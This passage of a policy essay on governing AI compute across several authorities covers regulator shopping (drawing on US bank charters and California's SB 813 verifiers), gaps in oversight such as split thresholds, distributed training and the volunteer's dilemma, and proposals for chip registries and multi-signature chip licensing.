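Moving to another authority also costs money. Suppose each point of strictness costs a company $10 million, leaving costs $20 million, and the most lenient authority has a strictness of 3. The company would leave an authority with a strictness of 8, because moving to the most lenient one would save it $50 million, but it would stay under one with a strictness of 5. An authority can keep the company only if its extra strictness costs the company no more than leaving would.

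Most companies face both arrangements at once. They can choose a country, but must then satisfy every authority that has a say there.

| Country | Planning office | Safety regulator | What the company faces | With an export rule of 7 in every country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Without the export rule, the company chooses country C and faces a strictness of 3. If the government that controls the supply of chips requires a strictness of 7 for every chip, the company gains nothing by choosing C over B. This rule adds a cumulative authority to every option the company has.

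### Why tenants move more easily than data centres

The owner of a large data centre can't take the building, power supply and cooling to another country. Once the site is running, local authorities can become much stricter before the owner would abandon it. Governments have most reason to offer lenient terms before construction, when the owner can still choose any country with enough land and electricity. A government could tighten the terms later, but a careful investor will expect this and ask for guarantees.

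A tenant has much less to move. It can copy its code, data and partly trained model to another provider and continue training there. It may have to pay off a contract and adapt some software, but training, unlike a chatbot service, doesn't need to happen near the users. If the move costs $1 million, a strict authority in the example above can demand only a tenth of a point more than the most lenient one. The Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia showed how easily tenants can go abroad. A very large tenant may stay where it is mainly because few providers have 10,000 advanced chips to spare.

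### What American banks do with a choice

American banks have been able to choose between state and federal charters since 1863. Federally chartered banks answer to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), while state-chartered banks answer to their state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

Some of these regulators get part of their income from bank fees, so they have a reason to keep banks happy. Rosen reports in *Switching primary federal regulators* (2005) that the OCC lost fees worth 2% of its budget when Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995. When Chase's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. Arthur Burns, chairman of the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, feared a "competition for laxity".

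Laxity is hard to measure when banks choose their regulators. A regulator that gives its banks good ratings may be lenient, or it may have attracted sound banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by studying banks that had no say in who examined them. Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate at most state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and rate the bank from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concern). Because the timetable is fixed, a bank shouldn't be in systematically worse health when federal examiners visit than when state examiners do.

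Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades in bank ratings, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. The two disagreed most about the quality of a bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital.

Banks were more likely to end up in severe distress if federal examiners had been tougher on them than state examiners. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of severe distress. States with more lenient examiners also had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues warned that these patterns don't establish cause. In the 2013 draft, they wrote that inconsistency "adversely impacts" regulation, but in the published version (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) they wrote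 only that it "may" do so.

The 1994 law also provides a rough test of cumulative authority. Before the rotation, both examiners oversaw a state-chartered bank at the same time, and the bank presumably had to satisfy the tougher one. Afterwards it faced the tougher one only half the time. Compared with similar banks whose oversight didn't change, the rotating banks got better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. Some of this may be due to fewer inspections, but a strict authority evidently has less influence when it alternates with a lenient one.

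Agarwal and colleagues then asked why state examiners were more lenient. Local unemployment had the largest effect. When it was one standard deviation higher, state examiners were about 50% more lenient relative to federal ones, apparently because they wanted to protect local jobs and lending. Examiners were also more lenient in states that spent less on training or had less experienced staff. In an earlier draft, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had said that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences, but in the later one they found no support for corruption. States whose examiners often left for jobs in finance were tougher, perhaps because they employed better people. This is evidence against the suspicion that career prospects make regulators lenient, at least in banking, where an examiner has thousands of possible employers.

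The rotation study measures leniency but provides less evidence on whether banks seek it out, because the banks couldn't choose their examiner. It does report that more banks set up in, or moved to, the states with more lenient examiners. Rosen studied banks' choice of regulator directly and reached a more favourable conclusion.

In *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), Rosen studied banks that switched between the three federal regulators, and his 2005 article extended the work to 1977–2003. Banks switched 2,298 times in those years, and nearly 11% of banks left a regulator at least once. He set aside switches that followed a merger, about a third of the total. Rosen reasoned that if regulators were competing by being lax, banks that switched should have taken more risk without earning more. He found that their returns stayed the same or rose, and that they were no more likely to fail. In an earlier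 version covering 1983–1999, *Do Regulators Search for the Quiet Life?* (2001), he found that the average return on equity rose from 9.98% in the year before a switch to 11.43% in the year after.

Managers had various reasons for switching regulators. Chase changed the regulator of its Delaware bank in 1990 so that the bank could sell insurance. Rosen also found signs that some banks were escaping examiners who wanted a "quiet life" and resisted any change that made work for them. Banks tended to leave when they were changing their business, whether toward more risk or less.

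Rosen's averages could include a few very harmful switches, and his data end before the most notorious one. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, became a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in home loans, which moved its supervision from the OCC and the Federal Reserve to a fourth federal body, the Office of Thrift Supervision. According to the government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the OCC had been examining Countrywide's property appraisals more closely and the Federal Reserve disliked one of its riskier types of mortgage. The Office of Thrift Supervision also oversaw Washington Mutual, whose collapse in 2008 was the largest bank failure in American history.

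An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that competition between regulators didn't cause the financial crisis. Most countries have a single bank supervisor, and the crisis hit many of them too. The British bank Northern Rock, for example, could not choose its regulator. This is a fair reply to the claim that forum-shopping caused the whole crisis, but it doesn't show that the choice of regulator was harmless at Countrywide, since a crisis can have several causes.

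### What carries over to compute

The finding about honest leniency probably applies to compute. A Malaysian official who hopes for jobs in Johor's data centres is in a similar position to a bank examiner in a state with high unemployment. Neither has to be corrupt to give a local employer the benefit of the doubt. Two countries with identical rules on data centres will probably also enforce them differently, since banking agencies within the same country did so with their shared rules.

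Rosen's reassuring result is harder to apply to AI compute. A bank that changed regulators stayed in the United States, where federal law and the conditions of deposit insurance kept the differences between regulators fairly small. The new regulator also had to approve the switch. A tenant that moves its training run to another country may escape the first country's rules entirely, and the new host may not ask why it left.

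Rosen also set aside externalities, or harms to people outside the authority's area, because he thought they weren't a big problem in banking. His example of an industry where they mattered was British electricity. For many years Britain didn't control sulphur from its power stations because the wind carried it to continental Europe. An authority that hosts a dangerous AI project is in a similar position, because it gets the investment and tax revenue while most of the possible victims live elsewhere.

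### Where to build or rent

How much a developer gains by moving depends on what each rule applies to. The American rule of November 2026 applies according to who the customer is, so a Chinese-owned tenant that leaves Johor faces the same licence requirement elsewhere, provided the chips are American-controlled. The tenant could still try to avoid the requirement by finding a data centre with Chinese-designed chips or by hiding its ownership.

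That rule concerns who the customer is, so it does little to stop a reckless developer from an unrestricted country. If such a developer dislikes one country's safety inspections, it can rent compute in another without breaking export law. The rule's exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia also creates a new way to seek lenient treatment, and may make it worthwhile for a cloud company there to come under American ownership.

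The European Union's AI Act applies to models offered in Europe wherever they were developed, so a developer that wants European customers can't avoid it by choosing a host country with laxer rules. A developer that only uses its model internally, outside Europe, can ignore the Act, though it might be the developer most worth inspecting.

### Which verifier to hire

California will soon give developers a choice of private overseers. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

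The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. A developer can choose a designated verifier, an auditor without the designation, or nobody, so the most lenient option is zero on the ten-point scale. The developer may pay the verifier at market rates, but the verifier may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency can suspend a verifier over conflicts of interest.

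This bans the crudest arrangement, in which a developer pays the verifier only if it passes. But a verifier that wants to be hired again still has an incentive to give its client a pass, even if no contract mentions it. The agency will have to work out how to detect this pressure. One sign would be a verifier that gets most of its income from a single developer.

Developers could benefit from shopping around even if every verifier were honest and equally strict. Suppose five verifiers each have a 1 in 5 chance of missing a serious flaw, and their errors are independent. A developer whose model has the flaw has a 20% chance of passing if it hires one verifier, but about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) if it keeps hiring until one of them passes the model. SB 813 doesn't require the developer to disclose the earlier failures. Verifiers must report each year on their methods, governance and funding,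 but not on the outcome of each assessment.

The final text of SB 813 rewards a favourable audit less than earlier drafts would have. Those drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), first gave the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or damage, and later a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Either would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final text, a court may consider an audit but needn't treat it as conclusive. This change gives developers less incentive to look for a lenient verifier, but also less reason to hire a strict one.

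### Which forum a state favours

Governments can also choose among authorities, and a powerful government can create a new one. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In June 2026 Guey, Bougault and colleagues compared it with 14 other international bodies and agreements in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. It was still a proposal then, with a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but nobody had settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions.

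Guey and colleagues scored how much each founding document emphasises various principles, then added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. China's proposal scored +2, the United Nations' dialogue on AI zero, the Council of Europe's AI convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. The organisation China proposes would admit any sovereign state, disregard its political values, and concentrate on spreading access to AI. No existing multilateral body combined all three.

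The scores measure stated priorities, and Guey and colleagues acknowledge that founding statements tend to be broader than negotiated law. China's accompanying action plan also lists safety and controllability among its principles. An organisation with a high score could turn out to be strict, though its documents contain little sign of inspections or penalties.

Guey and colleagues interpret the proposal using the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's idea of competitive regime creation. States that are unhappy with existing institutions build a new one to contest the rules, instead of only arguing for change from within. This goes further than ordinary forum-shopping because it adds an option. Where one authority's approval is enough, adding another authority can never force a company to meet a stricter standard. If a fourth authority with a strictness of 2 joins those at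 3, 5 and 8, the lowest strictness the company can choose falls from 3 to 2.

However, states don't automatically have this kind of choice. A country can belong to the Shanghai organisation and several others at once, and joining it wouldn't cancel duties under another treaty. Forum-shopping would become a problem if a government cited its membership to refuse inspections under a stricter agreement, or if members accepted each other's claims about what their data centres were doing without checking them.

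Many governments may also join the Shanghai body for reasons unrelated to avoiding oversight. None of the eight Western-led bodies and agreements in the comparison received the top score for helping countries that lack AI. A government that wants chips and training for its engineers could reasonably prefer a body that offers them. Supporters of strict oversight might do better to offer access to compute in return for inspection than to complain that Shanghai's terms are easier.

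### The case for choice

Charles Tiebout, who wrote the 1961 paper on metropolitan government with Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren, made the classic argument for choice among governments in 1956. He argued that towns offer different combinations of taxes and services and people move to the one that suits them, so a town that charges too much for bad services loses residents. Economists have since argued that regulators can also specialise, and that they lose firms if they are slow or unreasonable.

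The argument for having more than one authority oversee compute is strongest as a protection against abuse. If an official denies a university access to chips as a favour to a competitor, the university can apply to a second authority. However, a company that was refused for good reason can do the same.

Tiebout's result, as Rosen explains, requires free movement and no harm to outsiders. Tenants of data centres come close to meeting the first condition, but compute fails the second, as British power stations did. In his review of research on American company law, Rosen reports that companies' share prices held steady or rose slightly when they moved their legal home to another state, but fell when states passed laws that protected managers from hostile takeovers. He concluded that in both cases states served the managers, because managers decided where to incorporate. Authorities competing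 for compute would similarly serve developers and data-centre owners, which is fine only so far as those companies want what the public wants.

Competition can also push standards up. Political scientists call this the California effect, after the state's strict limits on pollution from cars. Manufacturers didn't want to lose California's drivers, other states adopted its limits, and Congress later tightened the national ones. European rules have spread in a similar way, because meeting the strictest large market's standard everywhere can be cheaper for a company than making several versions of a product.

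An authority's strict rules spread beyond its borders when it controls something that companies can't get elsewhere. Developers can't reach the EU's consumers by moving to another jurisdiction, so the EU is in a good position to spread its rules for AI models. A country that offers data centre operators only land and electricity will probably lose them if it alone imposes strict inspections. Even the EU's influence has limits, because a developer can release a separate European version of a model or delay its launch there.

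### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a minimum standard. If the three authorities in the first example agree that none will go below 5, the lowest standard the company can choose rises from 3 to 5, and any authority may still be stricter. Reaching that agreement may take years, and the authority at 3 will want something in return for the investment it gives up. The minimum also has to be high enough to make a difference, but not so high that it discourages countries from joining.

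Written standards aren't enough, since the bank examiners applied the same rules differently. Authorities would also need to check each other's work, for example by sending a mixed team to a sample of data centres. Agarwal and colleagues recommended "tripwires" that would bring in a more distant regulator, especially in hard times and at large institutions. For compute, a cluster above a certain size could trigger an inspection by officials from another country, though the host would have to let them into a building full of commercial secrets.

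Abolishing the most lenient authority is another way to raise the minimum. The United States merged the Office of Thrift Supervision into the OCC in 2011. Many small banks reportedly then switched to state charters, which suggests that some moved to the next most lenient authority.

To stop developers from picking a lenient verifier, a public body could assign one and pay it from a common fund. The assignment should be hard to predict. Banks knew roughly when federal examiners were due and began adjusting their accounts up to two quarters before. A random draw would make such preparation harder and would stop a developer from hiring one verifier after another until one passed it. But a random draw may send a cyberattack specialist to assess a biology model, and a bad verifier would no longer lose clients. The assigning body also becomes a single target for capture. California could adopt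 a weaker version without assigning verifiers, by requiring developers to register each assessment before it starts and publish the result.

A government can also attach its rules to the chip or the customer, so that moving to another country doesn't avoid them. A chip rule works as long as the government can trace the chip and threaten to cut off its owner's future supplies. It doesn't cover chips from rival suppliers, and it gives buyers a reason to look for them. A customer rule reaches people who only rent chips, but it requires cloud companies to find out who owns their customers, and a rule based on nationality will catch some harmless customers and miss some dangerous ones. Both kinds of rule stop customers from easily escaping regulation, but they do so by giving one government authority over data centres in other countries, which leaves honest customers with nowhere else to go if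 that government abuses its power.

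## Gaps that no authority covers

A gap is a use of compute that no authority sees or feels responsible for, even though several authorities exist. This differs from a company seeking out the most lenient authority, since that company still has to deal with one. A gap can arise even when every official is honest and careful. The authorities' remits may all exclude the use, so that none of them has the right to act. Each may hold part of the evidence without anyone putting the parts together. Or all of them may know enough to act, but each may leave it to another.

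### Remits that do not meet

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that rented chips in Johor could seem to be no authority's responsibility. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised, in guidance that WilmerHale describes as widely cited, that its rules didn't cover renting. Malaysian officials controlled only the movement of chips.

Both remits were reasonable when governments wrote them. Gaps of this kind probably open most often when a business changes faster than the law. Adding authorities doesn't necessarily close them, because every authority may review chip sales while none reviews chip rentals.

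Governments can look for such gaps before somebody else finds them. They might describe a fictitious tenant to every authority and ask each one in writing what it would do. If every authority names another office, or none answers, there is a gap. A law can then make one authority responsible for everything outside the others' remits, but such an open-ended power is easy to abuse.

### Three reports below the threshold

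Suppose three authorities each require a report when a customer uses more than 1 unit of compute in its area. One customer uses 0.4 units in each area, for a total of 1.2. No authority receives a report, even though all three have applied their rules correctly.

A single authority over the whole area would have seen the customer's total of 1.2 and acted, so dividing the oversight created this gap. Each additional authority would widen it, because the customer could keep another amount just below that authority's threshold. Lowering every threshold to 0.4 would catch this customer but also every ordinary customer of the same size, and officials might never get to the file that matters.

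Sharing information is a better answer, but authorities cannot simply add up their totals. Suppose two of the authorities oversee the same site, one as an electricity regulator and the other as a safety inspectorate. Their two figures of 0.4 then describe the same activity, and the true total is only 0.8. Such double counting would be common, because polycentric governance by definition involves overlapping remits. To avoid it, authorities have to share records that identify the site and the customer. They also need to recognise the same customer under different names, since one authority may know it as a Singaporean subsidiary and another as the parent company. These are the details that companies most want to keep confidential.

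### Training across many sites

This problem used to matter little for the largest training runs. Thousands of chips had to exchange results constantly over fast connections, so developers kept them in one building, where an inspector could see the whole project. Newer training methods need far less communication, so developers can divide the work between distant sites.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the work across several data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute chips over the internet without a central coordinator, although no project had fully achieved this when they wrote.

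Companies mostly spread their training because they can't get enough electricity in one place. The research organisation Epoch AI illustrates this in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* with a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first. The average site would draw more than 800 megawatts, so no planning office could overlook it, but the office might not know that the other eleven sites were working on the same model. A government can deal with this fairly simply by requiring the developer to report the whole run.

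Decentralised training is harder to oversee because there may be no developer to ask. If one host country refuses to allow it, that may not stop the training, since the remaining participants can carry on. These projects are small for now. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, and the largest active network had about one three-hundredth of the capacity of a leading data centre.

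However, the compute used in decentralised training projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, the decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at that scale but doubts that the organisers can gather enough chips this decade.

Overseers may have to deal with these projects well before they reach the frontier. The largest had used up to about 6 × 10^23 operations, and one more year of twentyfold growth would take them past the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI calculated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't translate directly to AI, which is a very different kind of work. Even so, a volunteer network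 could plausibly reach the threshold with no company to notify the European Commission.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that frontier training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. It also cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all distributed computing. That is a good objection to overseeing every AI computation, but a weaker one to overseeing only the largest projects. Kryś and colleagues point out that spreading a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and they expect the biggest companies to stay ahead. A large developer must still get its chips from a few suppliers, so sales records remain useful even where inspecting one building reveals little.

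### Counting linked sites together

The American rule of November 2026 addresses this problem with an aggregation clause for linked data centres. If the three sites in the threshold example worked as a single system, they would together count as 1.2. Morrison Foerster consider how sites are added up a key issue for companies to comment on.

The clause sets out the right calculation, but someone still needs the figures to carry it out. An operator with three sites knows whether they are linked and how much each customer uses. Three competing cloud companies can't see each other's records, so all three may report honestly without any of them knowing a customer's total use. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that regulators would struggle to detect divided workloads unless cloud providers shared information, and that work on customer checks was moving too slowly. The American rule has since required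 exporters to keep records of those checks, but only to find customers from restricted countries, and each exporter keeps its records separately.

The EU's threshold counts all the compute used to train a model, so it doesn't depend on which sites are linked. But it relies on the developer to add up the total.

### Waiting for somebody else to act

Suppose the authorities do share everything, and all of them know that the customer has passed the threshold. Each also knows that the others know, and may expect one of them to deal with it. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, modelled this situation as a game. He linked it to what the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané called diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander at an emergency waits for someone else to help.

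The game works as follows for a group of n overseers.

1. Every overseer gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody acts, they all get nothing.

2. An overseer who acts is sure of b − c.

3. Suppose each of the others holds back with probability q. An overseer who also holds back gets b unless all n − 1 others do the same, so it can expect b(1 − q^(n−1)).

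4. If all the overseers behave alike, the game settles where acting and holding back are equally attractive. If acting paid more, everyone would act, and each would then prefer to leave it to the rest. If holding back paid more, nobody would act, and each would then prefer to step in. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(n−1)) gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

5. The probability that all n hold back is q^n, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

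The cost might be staff time, a fight with the company's lawyers or an angry minister. If it is a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

| Overseers | Chance that each one holds back | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

A sole overseer always acts, because nobody else will. As the group grows, each member holds back more often, so the chance that anyone acts falls even though there are more potential volunteers. The overseers gain nothing from holding back, since each one still gets b − c on average, the same as if it always acted.

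This result depends on the assumptions that all the overseers have noticed the warning, that any one of them can deal with it, and that they all stand to gain and lose the same amounts. It also depends on them deciding at the same moment without talking to each other, and on nobody punishing silence. A captured authority doesn't fit the model, because it gains little or nothing when somebody acts.

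Real authorities can often see what the others are doing. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that players in this position choose how long to wait, each hoping that another will go first, while the delay harms them all. If overseers can read each other's files, one of them may therefore eventually act, but only after weeks of waiting, which is serious if a training run lasts only a few months. If those who act can share the burden, a larger group may do better than a small one.

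The evidence for the effect of group size is also mixed. *Let George Do It* observes that it isn't hard to find large groups that have overcome free-riding. In experiments, people tend to hold back more in larger groups, but the chance that nobody acts hasn't generally risen as the theory predicts. The table's figures are better read as an illustration of the danger than as a forecast.

One remedy is to make acting easier. In the formula, the chance that nobody acts is always below c/b, so lowering c helps a group of any size. If c falls from a fifth of b to a twentieth, that chance drops from 0.13 to about 0.02 with five overseers.

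### When a second agency makes things worse

Landau's argument for redundancy compared agencies to the parts of an aircraft, which work the same whether or not there is a spare. But an agency may do less when another agency has the same job. *Redundancy and Reliability* shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because people leave the work to each other.

Ting asked how many agencies a politician should assign to the same task. In his model, extra agencies can help when none of them shares the politician's aims. If even one agency has aims close to the politician's, extra agencies help less, and several may achieve less than one alone because each relies on the others.

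Suppose a government wants strict oversight of large clusters. Giving the job to both its export office and its energy regulator is a reasonable precaution if both care mainly about investment. But if the government already has a committed safety regulator, giving the other two the same duty may only encourage the safety regulator to make less effort. The government has to judge its agencies' aims in advance, which is hard when an agency could later be captured.

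Ting also found that a second agency can be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from the first. The threat of losing the task may keep an agency working, but it removes the secure jurisdiction that helps protect the agency from capture.

### What each body knew about a failing hospital

The failures at a hospital trust in Stafford, in central England, are a well-documented example of a gap. The Healthcare Commission, which regulated the quality of care, found serious understaffing, a lack of training and many management failures in the trust's emergency services. According to Channel 4's *Mid Staffs inquiry calls for ‘fundamental change’*, between 400 and 600 more patients than expected died there from 2005 to 2008. That figure is a statistical comparison, so it doesn't show how many deaths better care would have prevented.

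Robert Francis QC led an inquiry into the care itself, and then the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) into why so many overseers had missed the problem. He described the overseers as "a plethora of agencies, scrutiny groups, commissioners, regulators and professional bodies". They differed a good deal in what they knew.

- The Healthcare Commission had the death rates. As HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported, they had been high since April 2003, and in 2008 they led the commission to investigate.
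- Monitor decided which hospital trusts could become foundation trusts, a status that gives them more independence. It approved this one about a month before the investigation. HFMA's *Plain speaking* reports that Monitor didn't know about the commission's concerns. It had concentrated on finances and corporate governance.
- The regional health authority knew about the high death rates but preferred to explain them away. It supported the trust's application uncritically.
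- The Department of Health also scrutinised the trust before the application, but didn't give ministers the full picture.
- The local bodies that bought care for patients lacked the capacity to check its quality, according to HFMA, and local clinicians raised concerns too late.
- Local scrutiny committees and public involvement groups found no systemic failings.

Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) attributes the discovery partly to the death rates but mainly to persistent complaints from a group of patients and people close to them.

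The case is better evidence of unshared information than of the volunteer's dilemma. Monitor couldn't have been leaving the problem to the commission, because it didn't know the problem existed. The regional authority knew something, but it seems to have been defending the trust, which is closer to capture than to waiting for somebody else to act. A single government at the top wouldn't have been enough to prevent the gap either, because these bodies already belonged to one national health system under a minister.

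Patients and their families, who saw inside the hospital, finally exposed the failure. The public can't see inside a data centre, so overseers of compute need each other's warnings more than the hospital's overseers did.

### Duties to pass on warnings

Monitor accepted in *Mid Staffs* that it had authorised a trust it should not have. It said it would no longer approve a trust until the Care Quality Commission, the Healthcare Commission's successor, assured Monitor that it had no major concerns about the trust's care. Monitor also said the two regulators would share information about concerns.

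An office that approves large clusters could follow the same procedure. Before licensing 10,000 chips for Johor, for example, it would ask the other authorities whether they had concerns about the operator or its tenants, and it would need an explicit answer. Requiring an answer matters because Monitor had apparently taken the commission's silence as a good sign.

Authorities should also have to pass on serious warnings without being asked. Forwarding a file takes much less work than opening an investigation, so the duty lowers c, the amount an overseer loses by acting in the volunteer's dilemma. A penalty for silence would go further. If an overseer expected to lose at least c by staying silent, even when another had acted, speaking up would be at least as good for it as silence, whatever the others did.

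A penalty for silence can also produce too many warnings, since officials will forward anything that might later look bad. The duty should therefore clearly define a serious warning. It should also name a recipient who must decide what to do by a fixed date, because if ten offices receive a warning with no instructions, each can wait for another to act.

### A named lead authority

The volunteer's dilemma also has solutions in which one overseer always acts and the rest never do. Diekmann (1993) notes that groups usually can't reach them without coordination. A law can provide this coordination by naming a lead authority for each large cluster. In the model, the chance that nobody acts then falls to zero, because the lead knows that nobody else will step in.

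The collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International in 1991, after a huge fraud, shows how oversight split between authorities can fail. The bank was legally based in Luxembourg but ran much of its business from London. According to Hansard (1992), the record of British parliamentary debates, Lord Justice Bingham's inquiry concluded that the Bank of England had relied for too long on Luxembourg to take the lead. The inquiry also found weaknesses in communication between supervisors, auditors and shareholders.

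If a tenant has a company in Singapore, chips in Johor and a parent in Shenzhen, the lead authority for most purposes should probably be the one that can enter the data centre. The authority where the tenant is registered may see almost nothing of what the tenant does, even if it seems the natural lead. The other authorities should keep their own powers, and one of them should take over if the lead hasn't answered a serious warning within, say, two weeks. Otherwise, a buyer who captures the lead would also escape oversight by every authority that relies on it.

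### A shared chip registry

A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. The manufacturer would enter the chip's serial number, the buyer and seller would both confirm each sale, and the owner would report chips that were lost or scrapped. Inspectors could visit a random sample of sites to check the entries. To help with the threshold example, the registry would also have to include large rentals, because one tenant may be using three sites with different owners.

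Some parts of a registry already exist or are being developed, such as Malaysia's planned chip count and the monthly reports to BIS on American-owned buyers. According to National Law Review, the reports must also name each buyer's ultimate parent and any further users of the chips. Malaysian officials can compare the reports with their own count only if BIS shares them.

Countries could take a long time to agree on a full international registry. Eleven years passed between the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 and the date the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute took effect (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, 2024). Countries that already trust each other could begin sooner with a shared list of large clusters.

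A shared registry is also a new target for capture. Suppose three inspectorates each have a 0.2 probability of missing an undeclared cluster, and their errors are independent. All three miss it with probability 0.008. If they stop searching and rely on a registry instead, and there is a 0.05 probability that somebody has captured its staff and removed the entry, the risk of missing the cluster is about six times as high. But for activity that no inspectorate could recognise alone, the same registry cuts the probability of missing it from 1 to 0.05. Authorities should therefore use a registry to combine what they each see, and continue to inspect sites that aren't in it.

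An overseer could abuse the registry too. A government could use a list of every large cluster to locate its rivals' computing power, and a company could use it to see how much its competitors have bought. Bernabei and colleagues ask who could be trusted to verify how companies use chips, and how the verifier would keep the information secure. They doubt that companies would willingly let an agency such as the FBI log chip use and location in a national database, and recommend collecting only a limited set of critical information.

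The body that keeps the registry should have no power to license or disable chips. Each authority could hold its own dated copy, and comparing the copies would help reveal tampering, such as a deleted entry. But every extra copy would give a thief another place to steal the list. Authorities could reduce that risk by sharing only each customer's total and opening the detailed records when that total crosses the threshold.

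## Requiring several authorities to agree: shared chip controls and deadlock

An authority that refuses permission normally relies on others to obey. Some researchers want to remove that reliance by designing AI chips that run only while several authorities keep signing their permission. This would be the strictest form of cumulative authority, because an owner couldn't go ahead without approval and argue about it afterwards. Shared control might prevent one government from switching off a rival's chips, but it might also let one government stop everyone's. The outcome depends on what the authorities sign and what the chips do if signatures don't arrive.

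### How a chip can require several signatures

A digital signature relies on a pair of numbers called keys. The keyholder signs a message with a private key that it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that depends on such checks. A similar chip could check signatures from several keyholders.

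1. Somebody chooses the keyholders, and the chip's designers build the public keys into its circuits. Petrie leaves the choice open but mentions national regulators and countries that have joined an agreement.

2. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the keyholders, probably through its owner.

3. Each keyholder decides whether to sign a licence for that number. The number is new each time, so an old licence is no use.

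4. The chip checks the signatures. If enough of them are valid, it adds a set amount to its usage allowance.

5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When none is left, circuits that the chip can't work without stop.

6. The owner asks for another licence before that happens. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop the chips of owners who have done nothing wrong.

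A keyholder can stop chips by doing nothing, because its silence counts as refusal. Keyholders never send an order to stop, since it might not reach a chip that is offline or in an unknown place. The owners may not know whether a silent keyholder objects to something, wants a concession or is short of staff.

A shared control can require signatures from all keyholders or only from a quorum. With a quorum, no single keyholder can block a decision. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026) illustrates this benefit with employees who must sign off on a large purchase. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a quorum for chips, which would need signed messages from N of M "governors".

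Anyone who proposes shared control also has to specify whether signatures are required to disable a chip or to keep it running. If every government must sign, a single government that refuses can block a shutdown under the first design and cause one under the second.

### Votes on a single training run

Sastry and colleagues proposed sharing control of the "start switch" for the riskiest training runs through digital "votes" and "vetoes". Engineers would modify the chips to start a job only after all parties had signed it. The parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues called the idea speculative and thought only extreme circumstances might justify it.

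When keyholders sign each run separately, they can stop one dangerous project without disturbing others, but they can also refuse a company's project and approve a similar one from its competitor. Sastry and colleagues note that the same mechanism that stops a lone actor from imposing huge risks on others could give enormous power to every party with a veto. They add that well-intentioned vetoes have sometimes blocked the aims they were meant to serve.

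Keyholders also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and the details may be the developer's most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this kind of approval as moderately feasible within two to five years, but warns that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. Sastry and colleagues hoped that "zero-knowledge" proofs would help. These let a developer prove a precisely stated fact, such as that a run will stay below a certain size, without revealing anything else. But whether a run is too dangerous is partly a matter of judgement, so keyholders could see the same proofs and still disagree.

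### One permission for every chip

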